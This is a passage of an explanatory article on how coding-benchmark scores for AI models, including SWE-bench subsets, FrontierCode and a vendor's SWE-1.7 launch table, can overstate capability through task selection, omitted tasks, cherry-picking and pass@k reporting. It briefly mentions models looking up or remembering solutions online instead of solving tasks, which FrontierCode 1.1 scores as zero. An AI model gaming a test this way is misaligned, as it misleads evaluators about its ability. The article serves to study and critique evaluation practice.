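# Why a single benchmark subset can overstate a model's capability: task selection, pass-rate comparisons and unverified vendor results in AI coding

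## What a coding benchmark score is, and what a frontier-level claim infers from it

A coding benchmark is a fixed set of programming tasks with a rule for grading attempts at them. AI companies run their models on benchmarks and publish the results as percentages, usually in a table next to competitors' results. The headline percentage often covers only a subset of the benchmark's tasks, scored and reported separately. If a new model's score is close to the best in the table, the company may announce that the model performs at the "frontier", meaning about as well as the best models available at the time.

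An announcement based on a benchmark percentage depends on several decisions, most of which the results table doesn't show. People chose the tasks, wrote the tests, set up the software in which the model worked and decided what counts as success. Following one task from start to finish reveals most of these decisions.

### One task, from bug report to verdict

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) takes its tasks from GitHub, a website where many open-source projects keep their code. Users report bugs or request features there by opening an "issue". A developer with a fix submits a "pull request", a proposed set of changes to the code, and the project's maintainers decide whether to merge it. *SWE-bench* turns finished exchanges of this kind into test problems. One that the paper discusses in detail comes from Sphinx, a program that generates documentation for Python code.

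A user reported that Sphinx wrongly formatted the heading "Other Parameters" when the setting `napoleon_use_param` was on. The user pointed to the suspected code and gave examples for reproducing the error. A developer's fix later went into Sphinx, along with changes to the project's automated tests, which are short programs that run the code and check its output.

Jimenez and colleagues built tasks from histories like this one by splitting each merged pull request in two. Changes to test files became the grading tests, and all other changes became the reference solution. They restored the codebase to its state before the fix. For the problem statement, they used the issue's text and any comments posted before work on the pull request began, leaving out later comments because those could reveal the solution. They then ran the tests with and without the reference solution, and kept a task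 only if the solution made at least one failing test pass.

The two test runs also sort the tests by purpose. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), FAIL_TO_PASS tests fail on the old code and pass once the fix is in, so they check whether the bug is gone. PASS_TO_PASS tests pass both before and after the fix, so they check that it has not broken something else. The model is not shown either kind.

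In the Sphinx example, the model was SWE-Llama, a version of Meta's Code Llama that Jimenez and colleagues had trained further for this kind of task. They gave it the issue, some instructions, the full contents of the files that the reference solution edits, and a sample of the output format, 1,558 lines in all. It returned a patch, a file that lists which lines to delete and which to add. The patch changed the right function but made it behave as if `napoleon_use_param` were always on, whereas the reference solution checks the setting first.

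The grading software then restores the old codebase, installs it, adds the tests, applies the model's patch (with an automatic repair if the patch is slightly malformed) and runs everything. One Sphinx test generates documentation with the setting off and compares the result with the expected text. The two differed, so the test failed and the task counted as unresolved, even though SWE-Llama had found the right function. Every FAIL_TO_PASS and every PASS_TO_PASS test has to pass, so a patch also earns zero if it fixes only half the bug, or if it fixes the bug but breaks an unrelated feature.

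Many tasks are smaller than this one. OpenAI's example of a sound task comes from SymPy, a Python library for algebra. Its `kernS` function crashed on the input `(2*x)/(x-1)`, and the new test checks that it returns the right expression for that input.

### From verdicts to a percentage

A SWE-bench score is the percentage of tasks that a model resolves. In the original experiments, the best model, Anthropic's Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the full benchmark's 2,294 tasks, or about 45, when a search tool picked the files for it to read. Each task affects the score more in a smaller subset, by 0.2 percentage points in a subset of 500 tasks and by a full point in a subset of 100.

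A total score doesn't show which tasks a model solved. When Jimenez and colleagues gave the models the relevant files directly, Claude 2 resolved 110 tasks and the larger version of SWE-Llama resolved 91. Claude 2 solved only 42% of the tasks that SWE-Llama solved, although their totals suggest roughly similar ability.

In the 2023 experiments, models had to produce a patch in a single response. Models now usually work as agents: they open files, run commands, read the error messages and try again. A language model on its own only produces text, so this requires a harness (some papers call it a scaffold), the software around the model that gives it instructions, tools, time and retries. To compare language models, the SWE-bench team runs them all in mini-SWE-agent, which offers little more than a command line and a loop. Its full leaderboard also includes more elaborate systems that make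 several attempts and review them before submitting. The harness can greatly affect a model's score. OpenAI noted in 2024 that GPT-4's results on one SWE-bench subset ranged from 2.7% in an early harness to 28.3% in the best one.

A run is one complete attempt by a model at a task. A language model's output is partly random, so the same model can pass a task in one run and fail it in the next, and careful evaluators run each task several times. Reasoning effort is a setting, with levels such as "medium", "high" and "max", that controls how much computation a model uses before and while it answers. A published percentage therefore describes a model's results in a particular harness, at a particular effort level, over some number of runs on a particular list of tasks, though tables tend to print only the model's name.

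### SWE-bench, its subsets and FrontierCode

All of SWE-bench's tasks come from 12 popular Python projects. Jimenez and colleagues started from about 90,000 pull requests and discarded those that had not been merged, did not resolve an issue, did not change the tests or would not install and run properly. The remaining 2,294 tasks are unevenly spread across the projects, with 850 from Django, a framework for building websites. A typical reference solution changes about 15 lines in a codebase of some 400,000.

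Running a model on the whole collection is slow and expensive, so Jimenez and colleagues also released SWE-bench Lite, a deliberately easier set of 300 more self-contained tasks that concentrate on bug fixes. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that OpenAI published with the benchmark's creators in August 2024, was meant to exclude flawed tasks. OpenAI had found that some of the original tasks were close to impossible, because the issue was too vague or the tests checked for something the issue never mentioned. It hired 93 software developers to screen 1,699 tasks, had three of them judge each one, and dropped any task in which even one judge saw a serious problem. The tasks used can vary even when the subset's name doesn't. Epoch AI, a research group, runs *SWE-bench Verified* with only the 484 of the 500 tasks that it could validate on its infrastructure.

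Cognition, which sells the AI software engineering agent Devin, created FrontierCode, a newer benchmark with a stricter standard for success. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 8 June 2026) presents it as a measure of whether a project's maintainers would merge the code a model writes. Maintainers can reject code that passes every test, for instance because it ignores the project's conventions or changes files unnecessarily.

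Cognition had more than 20 maintainers from 36 open-source projects write the tasks, spending over 40 hours on each. A maintainer picks a piece of real work, describes it briefly and adds the project's usual rules on testing and style. The maintainer then writes the grading criteria, which is harder. Some criteria are ordinary tests. Others limit which files the model may change, or check that the tests the model wrote fail on the old code, as a meaningful test should. For qualities such as readability, a language model grades the patch against written instructions. To check the criteria, the maintainer tries to write a bad solution that passes and a good but unusual one that fails, and also writes four solutions of varying quality to see whether their scores differ as they should. A Cognition researcher reviews every task.

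Each criterion is either a "blocker", which an attempt must meet for the maintainer to accept the merge, or a lesser mark of quality. An attempt passes if it meets every blocker. FrontierCode also has a rubric score, a weighted score across all the criteria, which falls to zero if the attempt fails any blocker. Cognition runs each model five times at each of its reasoning efforts, averages the five results, and reports the average for the effort at which the model did best.

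Extended contains all 150 tasks, Main contains the 100 hardest, and Diamond contains the 50 hardest. Every model scores far lower on Diamond. Cognition keeps the tasks private to keep them out of training data, but has offered to run the evaluation for other developers. A revised version, 1.1, followed soon after. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, it reports results for Main and Extended and gives a run zero if the model looked up a solution online.

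### The launch of SWE-1.7

On 8 July 2026, a month after introducing FrontierCode, Cognition released a coding model of its own under the title "SWE-1.7: Frontier Intelligence at a Fraction of the Cost". Pan, Baronio and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-1.7*, wrote that it "reaches frontier-level intelligence at a much lower cost". They had started from Kimi K2.7, a model by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and trained it further by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. The slogan joins a claim about ability to a claim about price. The launch post's results table, which bears on ability, has the caption "Pass rate (%) on agentic coding benchmarks":

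| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 Main | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | SWE-Bench Multilingual |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-1.7 (Cognition) | 42.3% | 81.5% | 77.8% |
| Kimi K2.7 Code (Moonshot AI) | 30.1% | 72.7% | 73.5% |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 43.0% | 84.2% | 76.8% |
| Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 46.5% | 86.9% | 84.4% |
| Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | 38.5% | 83.0% | 80.5% |
| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | 24.5% | 81.0% | 74.5% |
| Composer 2.5 (Cursor) | 25.6% | 76.0% | 71.6% |
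| SWE-1.6 (Cognition) | 9.4% | 39.7% | 58.3% |

Terminal-Bench consists of tasks that an agent carries out through the command line. SWE-Bench Multilingual applies the SWE-bench approach to programming languages other than Python.

The FrontierCode results support the slogan best. SWE-1.7 scores 0.7 points below GPT-5.5 and 4.2 below Opus 4.8, but beats the older Opus 4.7 and is 12.2 points ahead of Kimi K2.7 Code. On Terminal-Bench, it trails Opus 4.8 by 5.4 points and also scores below GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, with GLM-5.2 half a point behind it. On SWE-Bench Multilingual, it scores slightly above GPT-5.5 and 6.6 points below Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 has the highest score on all three benchmarks. Cognition published these figures in the same post as the slogan, and much of what an outsider needs to examine the claim comes from Cognition's own publications.

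Whether a model counts as "frontier" also depends on which models it is compared with. According to Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* (2026), published two days after the launch, Cognition's head of research, Silas Alberti, had tested a newer model, Claude Fable 5, inside Devin and considered it the first Claude model he would trust to run overnight. Alberti also signed the SWE-1.7 post, whose table does not include Fable 5. The strongest competitors in that table are GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8.

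Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026), published in September, lists SWE-1.7 at 42.0% on FrontierCode 1.1 Main, 0.3 percentage points below the launch figure. Cognition released a harder benchmark in October with *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) and the newest model in the series on 24 November with *Introducing SWE-2.1* (2026). The July launch is still the clearest example because so much of its claim depends on one column.

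### Seven premises

Anyone who concludes from the FrontierCode column that SWE-1.7 is a frontier-level model relies on seven premises, mostly without noticing. If any of them is false, the model may still be as good as its maker believes, but the table is no longer a sufficient reason to think so. Even if each premise independently had a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all seven were true would be only about 48% (0.9⁷).

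1. The tasks represent the work. A buyer wants to know how the model will do on the buyer's own code. The evidence is 100 tasks, which Cognition selected from 150 for their difficulty.

2. The percentage counts what the reader thinks it counts. Most people would take 42.3% to mean that the model solved about 42 tasks out of 100. A percentage in a benchmark table can also be an average over repeated runs, a weighted mark with partial credit, or the best result from several settings.

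3. A pass means a solved task. The Sphinx tests caught a patch that worked only with one setting on. Here the reader trusts the tests and criteria to catch such mistakes in general, and to let through correct solutions that their author did not foresee. The reader also trusts that the model worked out its answer and did not find or remember someone else's.

4. The measurement is precise enough for the gap in question. SWE-1.7 and GPT-5.5 are 0.7 points apart. To call them level, one has to believe that the real difference between them is small, and that fresh runs or another hundred tasks of the same kind would not pull the two figures well apart.

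5. The rival models took the test under the same conditions. That covers the harness, the reasoning effort, the time allowed, the access to the internet and the number of runs.

6. Other people could obtain the number. Cognition built FrontierCode, trained SWE-1.7 and published the result. The premise is that a party with no stake in the outcome, measuring the same thing again, would also arrive at roughly 42.3%.

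7. Other tasks would give the same picture. "Frontier intelligence" describes the model and not its performance on one list of problems. The near-tie with GPT-5.5 would have to show up again on other benchmarks, and on programming work that nobody has made into a benchmark.

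## How the choice of tasks changes a score

A benchmark score is an average, so it depends on which tasks are included. Two people can test the same model on the same benchmark, agree on whether it passed each task, and still publish very different percentages because one of them reports only the harder tasks. Any claim that a model is frontier-level therefore depends heavily on the first premise, that the tasks represent the work.

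### The score as a weighted average

Sort a benchmark's tasks into groups, for instance by difficulty. Let p be the model's score within a group and w the group's share of all the tasks, so that the shares add up to 1. With k groups, the overall score S is

S = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₖpₖ

The p's measure how well the model does in a given harness and at a given reasoning effort. The w's depend only on the list of tasks, so whoever compiles the list sets them. Changing the w's changes S even if the model stays the same. This holds for pass rates and rubric scores, since both are averages over tasks.

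SWE-bench Verified is a good example because OpenAI asked annotators to estimate how long each fix would take an experienced developer. Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI models, breaks down its SWE-bench results by these estimates. The table shows Vals AI's figures for Claude Opus 4.8 and for Kimi K2.6, an earlier version of the model that Cognition built SWE-1.7 from.

| Estimated time to fix | Tasks | Share of tasks | Opus 4.8 | Kimi K2.6 |
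|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 194 | 38.8% | 93% | 88% |
| 15 minutes to 1 hour | 261 | 52.2% | 88% | 74% |
| 1 to 4 hours | 42 | 8.4% | 74% | 40% |
| Over 4 hours | 3 | 0.6% | 67% | 0% |
| All tasks | 500 | 100% | 88.6% | 76.2% |

For Opus 4.8, the formula gives 0.388 × 93 + 0.522 × 88 + 0.084 × 74 + 0.006 × 67, or 88.6. The two models are 5 points apart on the quickest fixes and 34 points apart on those that take one to four hours. The overall gap of 12.4 points is much closer to 5 than to 34 because 91% of the tasks take less than an hour.

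OpenAI estimated that about 22% of the tasks in the original SWE-bench would take more than an hour, compared with 9% in Verified. If Verified had the original proportions and each model kept its success rates on shorter and longer tasks, Opus 4.8 would score about 86.4% and Kimi K2.6 about 70.6%. The gap between them would grow from 12.4 points to almost 16.

The mix of short and long tasks can also decide which of two models ranks first. In the same results, Claude Sonnet 5 and Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash both score 79.6%. Gemini leads by 3 points on fixes that take under 15 minutes and by 2 points on those that take 15 minutes to an hour, while Sonnet 5 leads by 76% to 50% on fixes that take one to four hours. Sonnet 5 would therefore rank first if the benchmark had a larger share of long tasks, and Gemini if it had a smaller share. The one-to-four-hour group has only 42 tasks, and Sonnet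 5 leads by 11 of them, so the exact size of its lead is uncertain.

Tasks can be grouped by project as well as by difficulty. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) reports that Django supplies nearly half of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The five largest projects supply over 80%, and the five smallest about 8%. A model that is good at Django can therefore score high on SWE-bench Verified without being equally good at the other 11 projects. A team that doesn't use Django would need to weight the projects differently.

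### FrontierCode's three subsets

Lu and colleagues published results for all three subsets of FrontierCode 1.0 (Diamond, Main and Extended) when they introduced it. Each larger subset contains the smaller ones, so subtraction gives the scores on the 50 tasks that Main adds to Diamond and the 50 that Extended adds to Main.

Opus 4.8 averaged 34.3% over the 100 tasks in Main and 13.4% over the 50 of them in Diamond, so it averaged 55.2% on the other 50, or (100 × 34.3 − 50 × 13.4) / 50. The same calculation with Extended and Main gives 86.8% on the easiest 50 tasks.

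| Tasks | Opus 4.8 | Kimi K2.6 | Gap in points | Kimi's score relative to Opus's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond (hardest 50) | 13.4% | 3.8% | 9.6 | 28% |
| Main (hardest 100) | 34.3% | 16% | 18.3 | 47% |
| Extended (all 150) | 51.8% | 37% | 14.8 | 71% |
| Middle 50, by subtraction | 55.2% | 28.2% | 27.0 | 51% |
| Easiest 50, by subtraction | 86.8% | 79.0% | 7.8 | 91% |

These are rubric scores, not pass rates. Kimi K2.6 reaches 28%, 47% or 71% of Opus 4.8's score depending on the subset, and the two models are nearly level on the easiest 50 tasks. Someone who tested them only on those 50 would conclude that an open model had almost caught up. Lu and colleagues, who had results for all 150 tasks, described a large gap between open-source models and the frontier.

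As the last two columns show, how close the models look on a set of tasks depends on whether the gap is measured in points or as a ratio. On Diamond, the gap in points is one of the smallest in the table because neither model scores much, but Kimi's score is also at its lowest relative to Opus's. A company with a weaker model could truthfully announce that it comes within ten points of the leader on the hardest tasks, or that it achieves 71% of the leader's score on the full benchmark. Readers would learn less from either claim than from the two scores behind it. The gap in points is widest on the middle 50, where the tasks are hard enough that Kimi fails fairly often and easy enough that Opus does well on more than half.

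The figures obtained by subtraction are approximate for two reasons. First, if Cognition rounded Kimi's 16% and 37% to whole numbers, the figure for the middle 50 tasks could be off by about a point and the figure for the easiest 50 by up to two and a half. Second, Cognition reports each model at its best reasoning effort, which may differ between subsets. If Opus did best on Extended at "high" and on Main at "max", the subtraction would remove a higher Main score than Opus got at "high", making the result for the easiest tasks too low. Rounding aside, the figures can therefore understate a model's best score on those tasks but cannot overstate it.

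SWE-1.7's headline result a month later was a pass rate on Main, from version 1.1 of the benchmark. It doesn't belong in the table above for that reason, but the table still helps to interpret it. Main leaves out the easiest third of the benchmark, where a weaker model has the best chance of scoring close to a stronger one, so an easy selection cannot explain why SWE-1.7 came within a point of GPT-5.5. The tasks could still suit SWE-1.7 for reasons other than difficulty, such as the languages they use or the habits they reward.

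### Selecting by chance, difficulty, quality or date

People select benchmark tasks for many reasons, most of them respectable, and each kind of selection affects the weights differently.

The simplest way to choose a subset is to draw tasks at random. When Cognition first presented Devin in March 2024, it had tested the agent on a random quarter of SWE-bench to save time, as Jimenez and colleagues had done for some of their own experiments. According to Cognition's *SWE-bench technical report* (2024), Devin resolved 79 of 570 tasks, or 13.86%. The best earlier result was 4.80%, from Claude 2, which had been told which files to edit, while Devin had to find them. Cognition used that figure for the comparison even though Claude 2's result without such help, 1.96%, would have made Devin's lead look larger.

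In a random sample, every group of tasks has the same expected share as in the full benchmark, so any difference between the sample score and the full score comes from chance. With 570 tasks, chance would rarely shift Devin's score by more than about three points, far too little to explain a nine-point lead. Cognition left out 1,724 tasks, three quarters of the benchmark, but because it chose them at random, leaving them out had little effect on the score.

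Random subsets can be much smaller than that. *SWE-bench Verified Mini*, which Princeton's Holistic Agent Leaderboard uses, has 50 tasks that the leaderboard describes as a random selection from the 500. The leaderboard uses the smaller set because of cost. One agent running on Claude Opus 4.1 cost an average of $1,351 per run on those 50 tasks, before any discount for reusing earlier text, so all 500 would have cost more than $13,000. Scores on a small subset are less stable, and the same agent got 54% in one run and 68% in the other.

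Selecting tasks by difficulty deliberately changes how much easy and hard tasks count toward the score. In August 2024, the best agents scored 43% on SWE-bench Lite, an easier subset, and 20% on the full benchmark. FrontierCode Diamond is instead a subset of harder tasks. A hard subset is useful once the leading models solve nearly everything else. Vals AI no longer runs SWE-bench Verified on new models because the best one had reached 97% by September 2026, and the remaining differences between models were too small to be of much use.

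An easy subset can be just as useful for weak models. Li, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Capability Acquisition and Retention in Offline Agent Fine-Tuning*, compared ways of training small models with about 4 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model. Models of that size fail most of the harder tasks however they are trained, so the researchers used easier subsets of some benchmarks "to keep the scores informative". With their proposed training method, one model solved 59 of 89 selected SWE-bench Lite tasks in at least one of three attempts, up from 54 before training. The comparison is fair because both versions of the model were tested on the same 89 tasks. But the resulting score of 66% would be misleading beside another company's score on all 300 Lite tasks. If the model had failed the other 211, it would have scored 20% on the full set.

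The time labels behind such subsets are rough. Brand and Denain mention a small check by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in which engineers took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes to fix four issues labelled as taking under 15 minutes. Four issues are too few to establish how far off the labels are in general. Tasks that take people longer are also not always harder for models. In Vals AI's results, one of DeepSeek's models solves every task estimated at over an hour but only 95% of those estimated at between 15 minutes and an hour.

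Selection by quality is meant to remove tasks that no one could fairly be expected to solve. OpenAI did this for SWE-bench Verified, and GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2%. To check whether it had simply made the test easier, OpenAI compared scores within each difficulty group.

The weighted average explains why this check works. If a new subset only contains more easy tasks, the weights (w) change but the model's pass rate within each difficulty group (p) does not. OpenAI found that pattern when it compared SWE-bench with Lite. In Verified, scores rose within the difficulty groups, as one would expect if each group had contained impossible tasks and the screening had removed them. The effect was clearest in the two easiest groups, which contain most of the tasks. OpenAI ran each harness only once, so the figures for the smaller groups are unreliable.

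The mix of tasks changed as well. OpenAI kept as many of the longer tasks as it could and drew the rest at random from those that had passed the screening, but the share of tasks estimated at over an hour still fell from 22% to 9%. The jump from 16% to 33.2% therefore reflects both a fairer test and an easier mix. Screening also favours clearly written issues with unambiguous solutions, as Brand and Denain point out. They cite an Amazon analysis that classifies 87% of Verified's tasks as bug fixes. Programmers also have to design new features, often from vague requests, and a benchmark can lose such tasks because they are hard to grade.

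Evaluators select tasks by date mainly to guard against contamination, which is a model's exposure to benchmark tasks or their solutions during training. Half the issues in SWE-bench Verified date from 2020 or earlier, and some are 12 years old, so any current model's training data probably includes the projects' later code. LiveCodeBench, another coding benchmark, keeps adding problems, so evaluators can test a model only on those that appeared after its training data ends. However, newer tasks may also be easier or harder than older ones. Brand and Denain note that in SWE-bench Multimodal, a related benchmark, a model did better on issues from after its training cutoff, the opposite of what contamination would produce. They suggest that the newer issues may have been easier, but say there were too few to be sure.

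Many real subsets combine several of these methods. In *Pairing Matters*, Zhao, Poskitt and Lo (2026) wanted to test six harnesses with three models each. This would have taken 9,000 runs on the whole of SWE-bench Verified, so they used 100 tasks. They drew the tasks at random, recording the starting value so that others could repeat the draw, but set quotas to represent small projects better. Django's share fell from 46% to 33%. The difficulty mix stayed much the same, with 35 tasks of under 15 minutes, 56 of up to an hour and 9 longer ones. Applying that mix to the Vals AI figures would move the scores of Opus 4.8 and Kimi K2.6 by less than half a point. Django's smaller share could matter more, but checking this would require scores by project. The paper prints both distributions side by side, so readers can see which weights changed.

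### Tasks that would not run

A benchmark subset is sometimes unintentional. A SWE-bench task needs old versions of a project and its dependencies, and some of these no longer install properly or have tests that need internet access. Companies tend to drop the tasks that fail for technical reasons and report the pass rate on the rest.

GPT-5 is the best-known case. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5 for developers* (2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 74.9% on SWE-bench Verified. It explains in a note that this score omits 23 of the 500 tasks, which it lists by name, because their solutions did not pass reliably on OpenAI's infrastructure. Two days earlier, Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.1* had reported a score of 74.5% for Claude Opus 4.1 on all 500 tasks. Many readers would have concluded that GPT-5 was slightly ahead.

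GPT-5's score of 74.9% on 477 tasks means it solved about 357 of them. Its score on the full 500 would have been about 71.5% if it had failed all 23 missing tasks, and about 76.1% if it had solved them all. Opus 4.1's 74.5% lies between these bounds, so the published figures aren't enough to determine which model would have come first on the same 500 tasks. To stay ahead, GPT-5 would have needed to solve at least 16 of the missing 23, or 70%. It might well have done so, since that is a little below its average on the other tasks. In any case, a difference of 0.4 points would be too small to mean much.

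If a company omits a share f of the tasks, the published score differs from the full score by f times the difference between the model's scores on the kept and omitted tasks. OpenAI omitted 4.6% of the tasks, so the omission would have inflated GPT-5's score by one point only if GPT-5 scored about 22 points lower on the omitted tasks than on the rest.

Epoch AI leaves 16 tasks out of its own SWE-bench evaluation and checked how much this changes scores. GPT-5 Mini scored 59.9% on all 500 tasks on the SWE-bench team's leaderboard, and dropping the 16 would make that 59.8%. The model must have solved about 10 of the 16, roughly its usual rate. The largest possible difference is 3.2 points, for a model that solved everything except these 16 tasks. Epoch AI considers anything close to that unlikely, because at least one run on the leaderboard had solved 11 of them. It also reports that Anthropic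 tested Claude Sonnet 3.7 on 489 tasks, then later fixed the problems and returned to all 500. With 11 tasks missing, the possible scores on the full set span 2.2 points.

Epoch AI's check covers one model and a different list of omitted tasks, so it doesn't prove that OpenAI's omissions were equally harmless. OpenAI's omissions were spread unevenly across projects. It left out 7 of the 34 tasks from the plotting library Matplotlib and 3 of the 10 from Pylint, which checks Python code for mistakes, but only 2 of the 231 from Django (project totals from Zhao and colleagues). Yet there is little sign that OpenAI picked the tasks to suit GPT-5. *Introducing GPT-5* describes the 477 tasks as a fixed subset that OpenAI uses for all its SWE-bench runs. Anthropic had already noted in its announcement, published before GPT-5 came out, that scores for OpenAI's models were based on 477 tasks.

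Leaving out 23 tasks can change the order of two models that are half a point apart, but not of two that are 20 points apart. If a company lists the omitted tasks, as OpenAI did, others can at least rescore their own models on the same 477.

### Choosing after the results are known

Cherry-picking means looking at the results first and then reporting the tasks on which one's own model looks good. In all the cases so far, the selection rule could have been written before the model was tested: draw 570 tasks at random, keep the 100 hardest, or drop any that won't install. Such a rule may still produce an unrepresentative subset and a misleading headline, but it doesn't depend on how a particular model performed.

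Taken to the extreme, task selection can produce any score. Claude 2 beat SWE-Llama in Jimenez and colleagues' experiments, but on the 91 tasks that SWE-Llama resolved, SWE-Llama scores 100% by definition and Claude 2 only 42%. Publishing the results for only those 91 tasks would have reversed the ranking without falsifying any of them.

A company can overstate its model's ability by reporting only the best of several subset scores, even if it grades every task correctly and reports the score honestly. This is hard to spot. Suppose a company has five separate, equally difficult subsets of 100 tasks, and its model can be expected to solve 40% of the tasks in each. Because of luck, the five scores will differ, typically by about 5 points from the true 40%. Each score taken alone is an unbiased estimate, but the highest of the five is biased upward because the company selected it for being high.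 On average, the best of five such scores is about 45.7%, and the best of ten is about 47.5%.

Comparing the model with a rival on the same subset removes only part of the bias. If the subset contains easy tasks, both models score higher and the gap stays about the same. But some luck helps only one model, such as finding the right file on the first try or handling one library unusually well. The company chose the subset that favored its own model's good luck, without regard to the rival's luck. If it instead chooses the subset with the biggest lead over the rival, it also selects for the rival's bad luck.

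"Python tasks from the past two years" or "the hardest 50" may be a sensible way to choose tasks, but it is cherry-picking if the company tried a dozen such rules and chose the one with the best result after seeing the scores. Readers can't tell from the published table whether this happened, so it helps if the subset was publicly defined before the model existed.

Cognition defined FrontierCode Main as the 100 hardest tasks a month before it launched SWE-1.7, and had published every subset's results for the models it tested then. Still, the SWE-1.7 table shows Main without Extended, which version 1.1 also reports, and Cognition could have seen both scores before deciding. The possible bias is small, since there were only two subsets to choose from and all of Main's tasks are also in Extended. A bigger risk is that readers will quote only the FrontierCode column of the launch table because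 it makes the most striking comparison, and so choose the best of three results after seeing them.

Selecting tasks by their results can also make a model, or a benchmark, look worse than it is. If researchers collect the tasks that a model failed and test it on them again, it will usually do better the second time, because some of the failures were bad luck. Similarly, the audit in OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* covered 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not consistently solved. Such tasks are more likely than others to be faulty, so the share of flawed tasks among them is a poor estimate of the share across the benchmark's 500 tasks.

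### Small subsets built to match the whole benchmark

Looking at results before choosing tasks can inflate a system's score, but it can also help find a small subset on which each system's score is close to its score on the full benchmark. tinyBenchmarks, a method from 2024, estimates a model's performance on a whole benchmark from a small number of representative examples. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (Zheng, Han and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to coding agents.

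Zheng and colleagues' full benchmark has 350 tasks in eight groups of programming languages and compares general-purpose harnesses. Testing seven harnesses with three models each, three times per task, took 22,050 runs. That is too many to repeat each time a developer changes a prompt, so they looked for a subset that would give nearly the same results for much less money.

The researchers used the results of the 21 combinations of harness and model to find the subset. They sorted each language's tasks into four difficulty levels, according to how often the 21 combinations solved them. The subset had to contain ten tasks per language: two from the easiest level, two from the hardest and three from each of the levels in between. This fixed the mix of difficulty in advance, so the search could not select too many easy or hard tasks.

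A program then searched for the best ten tasks in each language. It began with a random choice that met the quotas, swapped one task at a time for another of the same difficulty level, and repeated the process from many other random choices. It rated subsets higher when the 21 scores were close to those on the full set, and penalised changes in the ranking. If two combinations were more than 5 points apart on the full set, the subset had to keep them in the same order and at least 2.5 points apart. Finally, it rejected subsets whose average cost per task differed too much from that of the full benchmark, since a set of cheap tasks would understate what an agent costs to run.

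To decide how many tasks were enough, Zheng and colleagues repeated the search with different subset sizes under nine settings, such as stricter or looser requirements for the ranking. Eight tasks per language were enough in two settings, nine were enough in three, and ten were needed in the other four. They chose ten per language, or 80 tasks in total, and called the subset Claw-SWE-Bench Lite.

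Averaged over the 21 combinations, the success rate is 66.10% on the full benchmark and 66.07% on the 80 tasks. This agreement is weak evidence that the subset is representative, because the program searched for tasks that would produce it. Zheng and colleagues ran a fairer test on six systems that were not used in the search, involving four new models and one new harness. The systems' scores on the 80 tasks differed from their scores on all 350 by at most 1.7 points, and their ranking was the same. A random set of 80 tasks would typically miss the full score by four or five points, so the careful selection seems to have made the subset much more accurate. However, six systems with one run each are a small sample, and some of the closeness may be luck.

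A run on the 80 tasks costs about a quarter as much as a run on the full set of 350. Zheng and colleagues recommend the small set for quick checks during development and the full set for final results. The search chose tasks that separated the 21 systems it was given, so a much stronger model might solve nearly all 80 while still failing a noticeable share of the other 270, which is a reason to rebuild such subsets from time to time. Even a subset that matched the full set perfectly would only reproduce the score on the 350 tasks, which come from public GitHub issues and share whatever biases those have.

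## What the reported percentage counts

Even when the list of tasks is fixed, a score can be calculated in several ways, because a model usually attempts each task several times. The second premise behind a frontier-level claim is that readers know which calculation was used.

### Five runs at one task

A model that passes a task in two of five attempts scores 40% on that task if the attempts are averaged, 100% if one success is enough, and 0% if all five must succeed.

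Researchers call the more generous measure pass@k: the probability that at least one of k attempts passes. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, gave the standard way to estimate it. Evaluators run the model n times on each task, where n is at least k, and count the passes, c. The estimate for that task is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. C(n, k) counts all the groups of k runs that one could draw from the n, and C(n − c, k) counts the groups that contain only failures. The fraction is therefore the chance of drawing nothing but failures. The pass@k of a whole benchmark is the average of these estimates over its tasks.

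With two passes in five runs, n is 5 and c is 2. Pass@1 is the ordinary average, 40%. Three of the ten possible pairs of runs contain only failures, so pass@2 is 1 − 3/10, or 70%. One of the ten possible groups of three contains only failures, so pass@3 is 90%. Any group of four or five includes at least one pass, so pass@4 and pass@5 are both 100%.

A simpler method treats 40% as the model's true success rate and calculates 1 − 0.6ᵏ, which gives 64% for two attempts and 78% for three. Chen and colleagues advised against this because the result is too low on average. The formula in effect draws runs with replacement, so the same failure can come up twice.

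Pass@k depends on how a model's successes are spread across tasks, which the average hides. Compare an erratic model that passes every task in two runs out of five with a consistent one that always passes 40% of the tasks and never passes the rest:

| Measure | Erratic model | Consistent model |
|---|---|---|
| Average over runs (pass@1) | 40% | 40% |
| pass@2 | 70% | 40% |
| pass@5 | 100% | 40% |
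| Tasks passed in all five runs | 0% | 40% |

The erratic model is more useful to someone who can easily check each answer and try again, but someone who leaves an agent to work overnight and merges whatever it produces would probably prefer the consistent one. Either measure can be the right one to report if the company names it and gives k. For instance, Li and colleagues' small model solved 59 of 89 tasks in at least one of three attempts. This is a pass@3 result, so comparing it with another model's average would overstate the small model's relative performance.

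### Submitting one answer out of many

Pass@k gives credit for a correct answer even if nobody could have picked it out from the wrong ones, but a coding agent that makes many attempts has to submit one of them without seeing the grading tests.

Chen and colleagues measured how much extra attempts helped Codex-S, an early OpenAI model for writing short Python functions. It solved 37.7% of their problems with a single attempt. Given 100 attempts per problem, it produced at least one correct answer for 77.5%. When the researchers submitted only the attempt to which the model had assigned the highest average probability, 44.5% were correct. This method gained about 7 of the roughly 40 percentage points possible if a correct attempt were always chosen when there was one.

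A result like the 44.5% is a legitimate score for the whole system, including its selection method, as long as that method doesn't use the hidden tests. But it comes from a hundred attempts, which cost far more than one, so it isn't directly comparable with a rival's single-attempt score.

### Best of four against the average of four

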